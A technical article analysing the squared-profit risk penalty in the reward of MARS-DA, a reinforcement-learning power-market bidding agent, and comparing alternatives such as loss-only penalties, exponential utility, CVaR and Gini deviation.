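Jiang and colleagues did not test negative values of β, so their results don't measure how much risk aversion harms exploration. A correct proof or answer is also valuable even if the model rarely finds it, whereas a rare trading profit may be pure luck.

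## A power-market bidding agent trained with the penalty

The unit of profit matters a great deal for MARS-DA, the bidding agent that Chen, Zhang and Wang released in May 2026. If its published reward takes profit in dollars, the reward peaks at a profit of $2 an hour, although the agent's reported profits run to thousands of dollars an hour. MARS-DA nevertheless had the best ratio of average profit to variability in both test periods. It is much less clear whether the squared penalty contributed to this result.

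### Two markets and two agents

MARS-DA sells the output of a simulated 100-megawatt (MW) gas plant, which can produce 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour. Chen, Zhang and Wang based the simulation on data from PJM, which runs the wholesale power market in all or parts of 13 US states and Washington, DC.

The market has two stages. Sellers first commit to deliver a certain amount in each hour of the next day, at the day-ahead price. A plant that then produces more than it promised sells the extra at the real-time price, and one that produces less has to buy the difference at that price. If the plant runs at full output and leaves a share q for the real-time market, its profit for the hour is

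x = 100 × [(1 − q)D + qR − C]

where D is the day-ahead price, R the real-time price and C the cost of producing one MWh. With D = $50, R = $45, C = $32 and q = 40%, the plant makes $1,600.

Neither market pays much better on average. According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the annual review by PJM's independent monitor, average prices in the two markets differed by 33 cents per MWh in 2025 and 9 cents in 2024. In individual hours, the differences are large and go both ways. A plant that moves output to the real-time market at random therefore takes on a lot of risk for almost no extra revenue on average, while one that can predict when real-time prices will be higher can earn much more.

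The most expensive hours come when the grid runs short of reserves. In 2025, PJM used shortage pricing in 147 five-minute intervals, 79 of them during a heatwave in June, and capped prices at $3,700 per MWh. A plant with costs of $32 per MWh that sold all its output at the cap for an hour would make $366,800, about what it would make in five days at $3,000 an hour. An agent trained on average profit might hold back a lot of output for a chance at such an hour. Chen, Zhang and Wang want to discourage this kind of jackpot-seeking.

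MARS-DA's structure provides a second defence against risk. A "Safe Agent" specialises in reliable day-ahead sales, and a "Speculator Agent" looks for profitable differences between the two prices. A third network, the Meta-Controller, weights their proposals according to market conditions, and the system uses the weighted average, which always lies between the two proposals. For example, if the Safe Agent proposes to sell 90% of output day-ahead, the Speculator proposes 20%, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the system sells 69% day-ahead.

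In *MARS*, Chen, Li and Wang (2025) had already used a controller over several agents to manage stock portfolios. The controller learned to maximise the ratio of average predicted value to its standard deviation, minus a penalty for predicted risk. The reward for each step subtracted trading costs and penalties for recent volatility and losses, but it did not square the profit.

### A peak at two dollars

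The published reward for MARS-DA is

r(x) = x/1000 − (5/2)(x/100)²

or 0.001x − 0.00025x², where x is the hour's profit. The peak is at 0.001/(2 × 0.00025) = 2. The table shows the reward for several profits, with x first in dollars and then in thousands of dollars.

| Hourly profit | Reward, x in dollars | Reward, x in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| −$1,000 | −251 | −0.00125 |
| $2 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
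| $1,000 | −249 | 0.00075 |
| $2,000 | −998 | 0.001 |
| $6,860 | −11,758 | −0.0049 |
| $366,800 | −33.6 million | −33.3 |

If x is in dollars, the reward for gaining $1,000 is nearly as low as the reward for losing it. The largest reward any profit can produce is a thousandth of a point, so the linear term hardly matters, and an agent that maximises this reward will try to keep its profit close to zero.

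No working power plant of this size operates near a profit of $2 an hour. Monitoring Analytics calculates that a carbon price of $50 a tonne would have added $16.85, or 52.2%, to the cost per MWh of a new combined-cycle gas plant in 2025, which implies a cost of about $32 without it. The average real-time price that year was $50.73, so a 100 MW plant running at full output would have made about $1,845 an hour before fixed costs, more than 900 times the $2 peak.

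MARS-DA's own reported profit is higher still, at $60.1 million in the 2022 test, or about $6,860 an hour if the total covers each hour of the year once. This is a little puzzling because it amounts to $68.60 per MWh at full output, while the average price in 2022 was $71.88, according to PJM (2023). That would leave only about $3 per MWh for fuel and other running costs, a tenth of the cost that Monitoring Analytics' figures imply for 2025. The simulated plant may be in an area with higher prices, or the profit figure may leave out some costs.

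Or the total may cover more than one pass through the year. Each test run had 200 episodes, and if every episode lasted a week, $60.1 million would average only about $1,790 an hour. But the paper's charts follow the results through a single year, which fits one pass better. On any of these readings, a typical profit is hundreds of times larger than $2.

A missing unit conversion could explain the low peak. If the program records profit in thousands of dollars, the peak is $2,000, close to what a gas plant could earn in an ordinary hour of 2025. That would be a more sensible target. The reward would still fall to zero at $4,000, however, and would be negative for an hour at the reported 2022 average. The formula doesn't specify which unit the program used. Chen, Zhang and Wang describe their market simulation as open source, so the unit can probably be checked in its code.

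The earlier stock-trading paper offers some indirect support for this explanation. Its reward starts with the portfolio's percentage return and subtracts the "total monetary transaction cost". Subtracting dollars from a percentage makes sense only if the program converts one of them first, so Chen, Li and Wang may have left a conversion out of that formula too.

The two terms also divide profit by different numbers, 1,000 and 100. This might be a misprint, but using the same number in both would raise the peak only to $200 (with 1,000) or $20 (with 100). With the original divisors, the coefficient of 5/2 would have to be 10,000 times smaller to put the peak at $20,000, comfortably above the average profit in 2022.

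### Sending power to the worse market

Even if an agent can't throw profit away directly, it can earn less by selling in the wrong market. Suppose the day-ahead price is $30 per MWh above the plant's cost, and the agent expects the real-time price to be $2 lower, with a standard deviation of $20. A seller has no reason to use the real-time market here, because it pays less on average and carries all the risk.

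If the agent leaves a share q of its output for the real-time market, its average profit is 3,000 − 200q dollars, with a standard deviation of 2,000q. With x in dollars, maximising the reward means minimising the average squared distance from $2, which is

(2,998 − 200q)² + (2,000q)²

The first term is the squared distance of the average from the target, and the second is the variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

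q = (200 × 2,998)/(200² + 2,000²) ≈ 0.148

The agent therefore sends about 15% of its output to the riskier, worse-paying market. This lowers its average profit by $30 an hour and adds a standard deviation of $297. The reward rises by about 22 points, because the lower average reduces the expected squared profit by twice as much as the added variance increases it.

With a true variance penalty, the agent would send no power to the real-time market, whatever the coefficient, because sending power there lowers the mean profit and raises its variance. The error therefore comes entirely from penalising the square of the average profit.

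If x is in thousands of dollars and the peak is $2,000, the error is smaller. The share falls from 15% to 5%, and it reaches zero when the day-ahead margin is $20 or less. With a margin of $68.60, the reported average for 2022, the share is 24% with the higher peak and 34% with the lower one.

In this example the agent loses only about 1% of its profit, because the two prices are close on average. With a gap of 33 cents, as in 2025, it would send 2.5% of its output to the worse market. The agent loses much more when it can predict a large price difference. If it expects the real-time price to be $30 lower, so that sales there break even on average, it sends 69% of its output there and its average profit falls from $3,000 to about $925. If it expects the real-time price to be $100 higher, it sells everything day-ahead and gives up an average of $10,000.

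Gas plants sometimes run at a loss for a few hours because stopping and restarting them would cost more. In those hours, the squared penalty pushes the agent in the other direction. The table gives the best real-time share for margins of $30 and −$30. The variance penalty uses the same coefficients as the published reward.

| Day-ahead margin per MWh | Real-time price, on average | Share with squared penalty | Share with variance penalty |
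|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $2 lower | 15% | 0% |
| $30 | $2 higher | 0% | 0.01% |
| −$30 | $2 lower | 0% | 0% |
| −$30 | $2 higher | 15% | 0.01% |

When the plant is losing $3,000 an hour, another dollar of profit raises the reward by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.001 from the linear term alone. The agent therefore accepts far more risk to reduce a loss than it would under the variance penalty.

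The variance penalty with these coefficients is also far too strict, because it makes the agent turn down almost all of a slightly better-paying market. Correcting for the mean would stop the agent from choosing to lose money, but the designer would still have to use a much smaller coefficient.

### Results in 2022 and 2024–25

Chen, Zhang and Wang tested MARS-DA on prices from 2022 and from a period in 2024–25, and compared it with four other methods. Two are standard training algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). The third is a version of PPO that focuses on the worst outcomes, measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR). The fourth, RollingOpt, doesn't learn and plans from 24-hour moving averages.

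The paper reports two other measures besides total profit and the Sharpe ratio. The Sortino ratio replaces the standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio with the downside deviation, which counts only results below a target, usually zero. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a high point to a later low point, as a percentage of the high point.

| Period | Method | Profit | Sharpe | Sortino | Maximum drawdown |
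|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MARS-DA | $60.1M | 0.978 | 3.142 | 2.84% |
| 2022 | CVaR PPO | $61.5M | 0.697 | 3.126 | 3.99% |
| 2022 | RollingOpt | $60.7M | 0.646 | 3.520 | 36.78% |
| 2022 | SAC | $62.4M | 0.424 | 3.226 | 3.15% |
| 2022 | PPO | $67.6M | 0.545 | 3.590 | 6.77% |
| 2024–25 | MARS-DA | $4.45M | 0.270 | 1.808 | 8.12% |
| 2024–25 | CVaR PPO | $2.86M | 0.248 | 1.150 | 55.91% |
| 2024–25 | RollingOpt | $1.15M | 0.145 | 0.478 | 61.63% |
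| 2024–25 | SAC | $1.70M | 0.126 | 0.713 | 55.48% |
| 2024–25 | PPO | $1.46M | 0.183 | 0.601 | 60.18% |

In 2022, MARS-DA had the best Sharpe ratio and the smallest drawdown, but it made the least money, earning $7.5 million less than plain PPO. Its Sortino ratio ranked fourth out of five.

Whether the steadier profits were worth giving up $7.5 million depends on how often the owner needs the money. If the Sharpe ratio uses hourly profits, PPO's profit had a standard deviation of about $14,000 an hour, twice that of MARS-DA. But much of this variation would even out over a year. If the hours were independent, the standard deviation of PPO's annual total would be about $1.3 million, far less than its $7.5 million lead. Power prices tend to stay high or low for days at a time, so the true figure is probably larger. Even so, an owner who looks only at annual results would have good reason to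 prefer PPO.

In 2024–25, MARS-DA was best on all four measures. It earned 56% more profit than CVaR PPO, the next best method, but their Sharpe ratios were close, at 0.270 and 0.248. The results are averages over 10 runs, and the table doesn't show how much the runs varied, so the order of these two methods could be partly luck.

The difference in drawdown is the most striking result, but the percentages are hard to interpret. If the high point is the profit accumulated so far, the same loss is a much larger percentage near the start of a test. At the 2022 average, MARS-DA would accumulate its first million dollars in about six days, when a $50,000 loss would be a 5% drawdown. The same loss at the end of the year would be less than 0.1%. This may be why RollingOpt had a 36.78% drawdown in 2022 and still earned slightly more than MARS-DA, with a better Sortino ratio.

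A similar effect could have widened the gap in 2024–25. A $500,000 loss is 11% of $4.45 million but 43% of $1.15 million. Part of MARS-DA's smaller drawdown may therefore reflect higher profits before the worst losses rather than smaller losses.

The two periods' profits are also hard to reconcile. The average PJM price was $33.74 in 2024 and $50.73 in 2025, or 47% and 71% of the 2022 average, while MARS-DA's profit fell to 7% of its 2022 total. Profit can fall much faster than price when fuel costs take up most of the revenue. But the 2022 profit seems to leave almost no revenue to cover fuel, so either the second test covers far fewer hours or the accounts differ in some other way.

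### Large gains explain most of the difference in risk

The squared penalty applies to the second moment of profit, which the paper doesn't report. It can be estimated from the total profit and the Sharpe ratio. If m is average hourly profit and S is the hourly Sharpe ratio, the standard deviation is m/S, so

second moment = m²(1 + 1/S²)

For MARS-DA in 2022, m is about $6,860 and the standard deviation is about $7,015, which gives a second moment of 96 million. The downside deviation is m divided by the Sortino ratio, or about $2,180. The next table shows the second moment and downside deviation for every method, relative to MARS-DA in the same period. These comparisons don't depend on the length of each test, as long as all the methods covered the same hours and the ratios use hourly profits.

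| Method | Second moment, 2022 | Downside deviation, 2022 | Second moment, 2024–25 | Downside deviation, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-DA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CVaR PPO | 1.57 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| RollingOpt | 1.69 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| SAC | 3.46 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| PPO | 2.70 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

MARS-DA had the lowest second moment of the five methods in 2022 and the highest in 2024–25. With x in dollars, the average reward depends almost entirely on the second moment, so MARS-DA would have the best average reward in 2022, when it made the least money, and the worst in 2024–25, when it made the most.

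The 2022 result is consistent with the penalty working as written, but also with many other forms of risk aversion, because MARS-DA had the lowest variance that year as well. The 2024–25 result is harder to credit to the penalty. MARS-DA didn't keep squared profits low in that period, so its success can't have come from doing so. This doesn't prove that the penalty failed to influence what the agent learned, because an agent can behave differently on new prices than it did in training.

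The downside deviations are more surprising, because they differ from MARS-DA's by at most 10% in 2022 and at most about 3% in 2024–25, even though the second moments differ several-fold. In 2022, PPO's standard deviation was twice MARS-DA's but its downside deviation was almost the same, so most of PPO's extra variability must have come from large gains. The downside deviations may be similar because every method lost money in the same hours, when both prices were below the plant's costs and moving output between the markets made little difference.

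If so, MARS-DA did avoid jackpots in 2022, as its designers wanted, but the owner got little protection from bad hours. In 2024–25, by contrast, MARS-DA had about twice the standard deviation of PPO and RollingOpt but nearly the same downside deviation, which suggests that it relied more on large gains than they did. That was good for the owner, but it is the opposite of what the squared penalty is supposed to encourage.

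### What produced the better results

The most direct test of the penalty would compare MARS-DA with the same system trained on plain profit. None of the reported ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a system) makes this comparison or varies the penalty's coefficient.

The structure of MARS-DA also limits what the penalty can do. Once the Safe Agent and the Speculator are fixed, the controller can only choose a blend of their proposals. Even if its reward peaks at a profit of $2 an hour, it can't bring profit that low when both agents propose allocations that earn thousands. A badly scaled penalty may therefore have done much less damage here than it would to a single agent that chose its bids freely. For the same reason, much of the system's steadiness could come from the two agents.

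The most useful ablation replaced the controller with fixed weights of one half for each agent. In 2022, this static mix earned $77.5 million, more than any method in the main comparison, but its Sharpe ratio was only 0.458. According to the text, the full system earned $64.3 million with a Sharpe ratio of 0.920. Learning when to rely on each agent roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio and lowered profit by 17%. It also cut the second moment by about 74%, estimated as before.

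A controller trained on a squared penalty might well make that trade, but the static mix has no trained controller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of adjusting the weights. A controller trained on plain profit might also have raised the Sharpe ratio, if it learned to use the Speculator only in hours when real-time prices were predictable.

The figures for the full system also disagree within the paper. The main results give a profit of $60.1 million, a Sharpe ratio of 0.978 and a drawdown of 2.84% in 2022, while the discussion of the static mix gives $64.3 million, 0.920 and 0.90%. They may come from different sets of runs. Both Sharpe ratios are much higher than the static mix's, so the conclusion about learned weights still holds. But the $4.2 million discrepancy in profit is large compared with the differences between most of the methods in 2022.

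Two other ablations reuse methods from the main comparison. Chen, Zhang and Wang use the ordinary SAC agent, with the same Sharpe ratio of 0.424, in place of an ensemble of identical agents, and CVaR PPO as the best single agent. Neither is MARS-DA with one part removed. Both may differ from it in training algorithm and reward as well as in the number of agents, so the comparisons don't show that having two specialised agents caused the improvement.

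In the last ablation, Chen, Zhang and Wang added a third agent that tried to keep the split between the two markets close to even. The Sharpe ratio fell from 0.978 to 0.601, and the drawdown rose to 4.04%. A controller could ignore the third agent and do what the original system does, so the extra agent can't have lowered the best achievable result. They attribute the worse results to the difficulty of coordinating three agents. Their explanation is plausible, and it implies that differences in how well training goes can change the Sharpe ratio by more than a third. An effect of that size could easily hide the effect of a penalty or be mistaken for it.

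Chen, Zhang and Wang explain MARS-DA's resilience differently. They argue that the controller learned to hedge by relying less on the Speculator when prices were extremely volatile. Their main numerical evidence is a correlation of −0.075 between the Speculator's weight and volatility in 2022, which they interpret as "sophisticated contrarian hedging behavior". In a straight-line fit, volatility would account for only about 0.6% of the variation in the weight. If each day of the year were an independent observation, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

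The paper also defines this score in two ways. One, in the description of the measures, is the correlation between the controller's weights and the strategy that would have been best in hindsight. Under that definition, a score of −0.075 would mean that the controller's choices were almost unrelated to the best ones, with a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

A correlation over all hours could miss a response that occurs only in extreme hours, and one of the paper's charts shows the controller shifting weight to the Safe Agent during price spikes. A better test would compare the Speculator's average weight in the most volatile 1% of hours with its average weight in the rest.

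They also say the controller's "allocation entropy" of 0.517 confirms that it actively switched between the agents. This entropy measures how evenly the controller divides the weight, so the value suggests that both agents received some. But if the measure uses natural logarithms and averages over hours, a constant mix of about 79% and 21% would have the same entropy without any switching.

The earlier stock-trading system is another reason not to give the penalty too much credit. Chen, Li and Wang report that the system, which did not square profit, significantly reduced volatility and drawdown while keeping returns competitive. Stock trading differs from selling power, but a controller over several agents can evidently reduce risk with other objectives.

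The results are still evidence that the whole system worked in simulation. It had the highest Sharpe ratio in two different periods, and its learned weights produced much steadier profits than a fixed mix of the same agents. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers could keep the two agents fixed and retrain the controller three times: on plain profit, on a reward that peaks at a profit of $2,000 an hour, and on one that peaks at $20,000 an hour. Comparing the largest gains and losses of each version would show whether the penalty made the plant's income safer or only removed its most profitable hours.

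## Other ways to discourage risky gains

A designer can discourage jackpots without squaring profit. Four tests help compare the alternatives. They use the earlier choice between a certain $40 and a jackpot with a 10% chance of paying $500. Reflecting the jackpot around its $50 average gives a disaster gamble, which has a 90% chance of paying $100 and a 10% chance of losing $400.

The tests check whether a method scores the jackpot below the $40, whether it scores the disaster lower still, whether a larger sure profit always scores higher, and whether the agent's choices stay the same if the program records profit in thousands of dollars without adjusting any coefficient. The last two resemble conditions that a "coherent" risk measure has to meet. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019) list four such conditions in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*. One concerns outcomes that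 are always better than others, and another requires the measured risk to double when all outcomes double.

The certain $40 scores 32 under the squared penalty and 40 under every other method in the table. The other scores are in brackets.

| Method | Rejects the jackpot? | Scores the disaster lower still? | Always prefers more sure profit? | Same choices in any unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, b = 0.005 | Yes (−75) | No (−75) | No | No |
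| Squared losses only, b = 0.005 | No (50) | Yes (−30) | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric damping of 60% | Yes (20) | Yes (−4) | Only within one source of profit | Yes |
| Monotone mean-variance, b = 0.005 | Yes (5.6) | Yes (−62.5) | Yes | No |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | Yes (10.5) | Yes (−176) | Yes | No |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Yes (0) | Yes (−400) | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus Gini deviation | Yes (5) | No (5) | Yes | Yes |

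The damping row assumes that the $40 comes from ordinary sales and that both gambles come from speculation. Each exponential score is the guaranteed amount that the agent would value as much as the option.

### Penalising only losses

A one-sided penalty squares profit only when it is negative:

r(x) = x − b × min(x, 0)²

This leaves gains unchanged, so the jackpot scores its full average of $50, more than the $40. If an agent never loses money, training on this reward is the same as training on plain profit.

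Penalising shortfalls below a target instead of losses makes the agent more cautious. With a target of $100, the certain $40 scores 22 and the jackpot scores 5. The penalty applies to the nine hours in ten when the jackpot pays nothing, but the $500 hour still counts in full, so the agent chooses the jackpot once the prize exceeds $670.

A measure of risk should count the size of a shortfall as well as its frequency. In *Beyond Exponential Utility Functions*, Gosavi, Das and Murray compare two options that both average $820. One pays $900 with a 90% chance and $100 otherwise, while the other pays $900 with an 80% chance and $500 otherwise. The first option looks safer if risk means the chance of earning less than $600, which is 10% for the first and 20% for the second, but its bad result is far worse. The average squared shortfall below $600 is 25,000 for the first option and 2,000 for the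 second, so this measure more sensibly ranks the first as riskier.

### Damping speculative profit

Market-making agents use a different kind of one-sided penalty. A market maker continually offers to buy and sell a stock and earns the spread, the gap between its two prices. It also holds an inventory of stock, whose value can rise or fall between trades. Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the reward for gains on inventory but count losses in full:

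reward = profit − max(0, η × inventory × price change)

With η = 0.6, a $50 gain on inventory counts as $20, and a $50 loss counts as $50.

They tested the agent on ten stocks, using market data from 2010. Compared with training on plain profit, damping of 60% reduced the standard deviation of daily profit on every stock, by 64% to 97%. Average profit rose on five stocks and fell on the other five, but 40 test days are too few to measure the averages reliably. On one stock, for example, the undamped agent's average was 39.6, with a standard error of about 40. A symmetric version, which also damped losses, made profits more variable on nine of the ten stocks, probably because it made losses look smaller to the agent.

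A power seller could apply the same idea. The hourly profit of the 100 MW gas plant can be rearranged as

100 × (D − C) + 100 × q × (R − D)

where D and R are again the day-ahead and real-time prices, C is the cost per MWh and q is the share left for the real-time market. The first term is the profit from selling everything in advance, and the second is the gain or loss from waiting. Suppose the designer damps only gains in the second term by 60%, and the price difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20. The agent then uses the real-time market only if it expects prices there to be at least about $7.30 higher. The plant's margin D − C doesn't affect this decision, so the agent has no reason to send power to the worse market just to lower its profit.

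But damping doesn't limit the size of a bet. Once the expected price difference is large enough, the power seller gets the highest reward by leaving all its output for the real-time market. Later market-making research suggests a similar weakness. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent with the damped reward earned good profits over 150 test sessions but managed its inventory poorly. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) combines damping with a separate penalty for large inventories. *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020) limits gains more strictly. One of its rewards ignores all gains on unsold inventory, and another also caps the gains from completed trades.

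### Flattening the curve above the peak

The squared penalty fails the third test because its curve falls after the peak. Monotone mean-variance replaces the falling part with a flat line:

u(x) = x − bx² for x up to 1/(2b), and 1/(4b) above that

Used alone, this curve would make the agent indifferent between a sure $100 and a sure $250. The full method therefore measures profit from a target y and chooses the y that gives the highest average of

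y + u(x − y)

For a sure profit, the best target is the profit itself, so a sure $250 scores 250. For the jackpot, the best target is about $11, and the curve becomes flat at $111. The jackpot therefore scores 5.6. An ordinary mean-variance agent could get the same score by throwing away $389 of each $500 win, but this agent keeps the money.

The drawback is that the size of a windfall does not affect the agent's score. A 10% chance of $5,000 also scores 5.6, so the agent would choose a certain $40 over a gamble worth $500 on average. Many owners would find that too cautious. The method also has to adjust the target during training, much as the mean correction adjusts its estimate of average profit.

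### A separate target for each step

Cacciamani and colleagues give each step of the episode its own target. In their basic version, the target is the average reward at that step, and the penalty depends on how far actual rewards differ from it. A solar farm that earns nothing at night and a fixed $100 an hour during the day would incur no penalty, since its profit varies only on a known schedule. They show that, in general, no squared penalty on each reward can reproduce this objective.

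One test of the idea used an agent that had to sell a million shares within five days. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while waiting exposes the seller to market swings. An extremely risk-averse seller should sell everything at once, but an agent penalised for per-step variance around one common average never did, because selling immediately concentrates the trading loss in the first step and so increases the penalty. With separate targets instead of a common average, the most risk-averse agent did sell everything in the first step.

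The results were odder in a grid where the agent gained 35 points for reaching a goal and lost 35 for hitting an obstacle and 1 for every other move. Moves went astray at random 8% of the time. At moderate risk aversion, the agent got close to the goal in three moves, then wasted two more before entering it. Random errors often delayed the agent, so the average reward at the fourth step was low, and collecting 35 points then would have counted as a large deviation. By the sixth step, arrival was likely enough to justify a high target.

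Cacciamani and colleagues then tried monotone mean-variance with a target for each step, but some agents still wasted moves. An exponential version removed the round trips but not all of the unnecessary steps. The researchers expect such problems to be uncommon in finance, where the timing of rewards is usually more predictable. The timing of electricity price spikes is hard to predict, so a power seller may be more like the agent in the grid. The researchers also point out that training with neural networks may miss these small, strange improvements. That would help in practice, but it means relying on the algorithm not to fully achieve its stated goal.

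### Exponential utility

Exponential utility avoids both the peak and the flat section. In the form used in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), it is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−βx))/β

For positive β, utility always rises with profit but never exceeds 1/β. Adding $100 to every outcome multiplies all the e^(−βx) terms by the same number, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Unlike the squared penalty, exponential utility doesn't make the agent more cautious as profit rises.

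The same property helps when the designer applies the utility to the total return of an episode. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past earnings only multiply the score by a constant, and the agent doesn't need to remember them to choose its next action. Applying the utility to each step's profit and adding up the results is easier, but it again ignores correlations between steps.

Large losses can make exponential utility overflow. With β = 0.01, losing $500 gives a utility of about −14,700, and losing $8,900 gives a number too large for the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use. The squared penalty with b = 0.005 would give the $8,900 loss a reward of about −405,000, which is easy to store. Gosavi and his co-authors point out that exponential utility breaks down when rewards vary widely, which is also when risk aversion matters most.

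Vittori and colleagues tried an exponential reward for option hedging. At high risk aversion, the rewards grew extremely large and the algorithm crashed, while at very low risk aversion the agent learned nothing because the reward was almost constant. They print the reward as e^(−λx), which falls as profit rises, so the formula presumably lacks a leading minus sign.

The second problem is easier to fix than the first. With λ = 0.0001, profits of −$1 and $1 give exponentials of 1.0001 and 0.9999. Subtracting each from 1 and dividing by λ restores a difference of almost exactly 2. This kind of rescaling cannot make large losses harmless, because their exponentials are still enormously larger than those of ordinary results.

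Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, show what this does to learning on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task. They trained a network to predict the exponential of the return at four settings, some risk-averse and some risk-seeking. The predictions and training signals almost vanished in the risk-averse settings and became huge in the risk-seeking ones, and only one setting led to a good policy. When they had the network predict the exponent instead, and scaled and clipped the training signal, all four settings worked. CartPole involves no chance, so this test shows only that the numbers stayed manageable, not that the agents judged risk well. Granados and Pacheco also report good risk-sensitive policies on simulated robots with added risks.

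*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) addresses the same instability with a training error that depends on the difference between predicted and observed values rather than on how large those values are.

Gosavi and his co-authors instead replace exponential utility with its approximation for small β, the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The approximation is poor for the gambles in the table. It values both at −62.5, whereas exponential utility values the jackpot at 10.5 and the disaster at −176. The approximation prevents numerical overflow, but the agent also stops distinguishing rare gains from rare losses.

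### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR(G) = average of G, given that G ≤ q

where G is the return and q is the level below which a fraction α of returns fall. It passes all four tests with α = 5%. But a low α makes the agent extremely cautious, since a certain $1 scores higher than a 90% chance of $500. A high α can reverse the second test. At 50%, any gamble and its mirror image score the same, and at 90% the disaster scores 44 while the jackpot scores 0.

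CVaR is also hard to optimize. The usual method runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls one result of this "blindness to success". In the paper's version of the guarded maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move, up to a total of 32. In a fifth of episodes, the guard on the short route deducts an average of 32 points. The long route gives the best CVaR.

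Greenberg and colleagues trained with α = 5% and batches of 400 episodes, so each update used the 20 worst. The agent took the long route in up to half the episodes in a batch, but these were never among the 20 worst. In most updates, the agent had reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the 20, and all had the same return of −32. Because the returns were identical, the training signal was zero. The researchers prove that a larger batch makes the agent even less likely to escape this situation, because the worst 5% of a larger sample more reliably consists of identical failures.

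One remedy trains the agent on all the episodes at first, then gradually narrows the focus to the worst ones. On its own, this taught the agent the risky short route. Running more episodes with difficult conditions, such as an expensive guard, did not work alone either. Combining the two methods taught the agent the long route, but a designer can do this only with some control over the training conditions.

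More recent methods try to learn from every episode. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps the good episodes but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) combines the usual CVaR training with a method that uses all the data to learn the levels below which different fractions of returns fall. The combined algorithm consistently did better than existing methods in the paper's tests.

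Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for fine-tuning language models, trains a model to produce answers that score well on a predictor of human preferences. A model can score well on average and still give a few very harmful answers, so *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a CVaR objective to this training.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose users can choose α when they run it. They use an equivalent formula for CVaR, the largest value over all thresholds y of

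y − (1/α) × average of max(y − G, 0)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) penalises only shortfalls in G below a threshold that training adjusts. Here G is an answer's predicted rating minus a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. CVaR suits this problem because the designers want fewer terrible answers but don't object to rare brilliant ones. In tests on three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, a single model with an adjustable risk level α performed about as well as separate models trained for each α. Feeding α into the model's parameters controlled risk more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

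An agent can score as low-risk even when it is likely to cause the outcome its owner fears. Di Castro and his co-authors consider a gambler who bets $1 at a time on a fair coin and stops when broke. A gambler who starts with $1 has about a 75% chance of going broke within 10 tosses, while one who starts with $20 cannot go broke that soon. But the first gambler can lose only $1, and the variance of that gambler's final wealth is about 4.2, compared with 10 for the second. Both the variance and the CVaR of profit therefore rate the gambler with $1 as safer. If the owner wants to avoid bankruptcy, the reward has to depend on how much money is left.

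### Gini deviation

Gini deviation is half the average distance between two independent outcomes of the same gamble:

Gini deviation = ½ × average of |X₁ − X₂|

Unlike variance, Gini deviation grows in proportion to the outcomes, so subtracting it from the mean gives the same choices whether outcomes are measured in dollars or cents. For this reason, Luo and colleagues chose it to replace variance in the maze and spacecraft tests.

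The mean minus the Gini deviation equals the average of the worse of two independent outcomes. For the jackpot, both outcomes are $500 only 1% of the time, so the score is 5. The score is also a weighted average of the outcomes, with a weight of nearly 2 for the worst, 1 for the middle one and nearly 0 for the best. Good episodes therefore still contribute to training, unlike in the usual CVaR method.

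Flipping a gamble around its mean doesn't change the distances between its outcomes, so Gini deviation penalizes a small chance of a large gain as much as the mirror-image chance of a large loss. If the penalty's coefficient is too large, the agent also refuses free chances to win money. For example, if the designer subtracts twice the Gini deviation from the mean, a free 10% chance of $500 scores 50 − 90 = −40, so the agent prefers getting nothing, which scores 0.

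The main drawback is that each update needs many complete episodes. Luo and colleagues collected 50 in the maze and 30 in the spacecraft task, though they reused some for several updates. For a power seller with one-day episodes, collecting 50 in a real market would take 50 days of trading, though a simulation would be much faster.

### Checks before training with a squared penalty

A squared penalty is easier to add than most of these alternatives, and a few simple checks would catch its worst failures. The designer should first find the dollar profit at which the reward peaks. The formula a/(2b) gives this profit only in the program's unit, and the code may rescale profit before squaring it. Running the program's own reward function on a range of dollar profits is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

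The next step is to compare the peak with profits from past operation or from a simple strategy run on past prices. Vittori and colleagues chose their range of risk aversion this way, after measuring typical profit and volatility. The comparison should include rare extremes as well as ordinary hours. The peak is too low if many profits lie above it, and the penalty does little if even the largest profits are below a tenth of it.

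Scoring a few known strategies by hand takes only minutes. These should include standing idle, a steady profit, twice that profit, a jackpot and a disaster. For the power-market agent of Chen and colleagues, an ordinary profit of $1,845 an hour scores about −849 if profit is measured in dollars, while standing idle scores zero. If profit is measured in thousands of dollars, the same profit scores 0.00099, but doubling it to $3,690 lowers the score to 0.00029. From either result, the designer could spot a problem before training. If the agent can end an episode early, the designer should also score whole episodes, including one that ends immediately.

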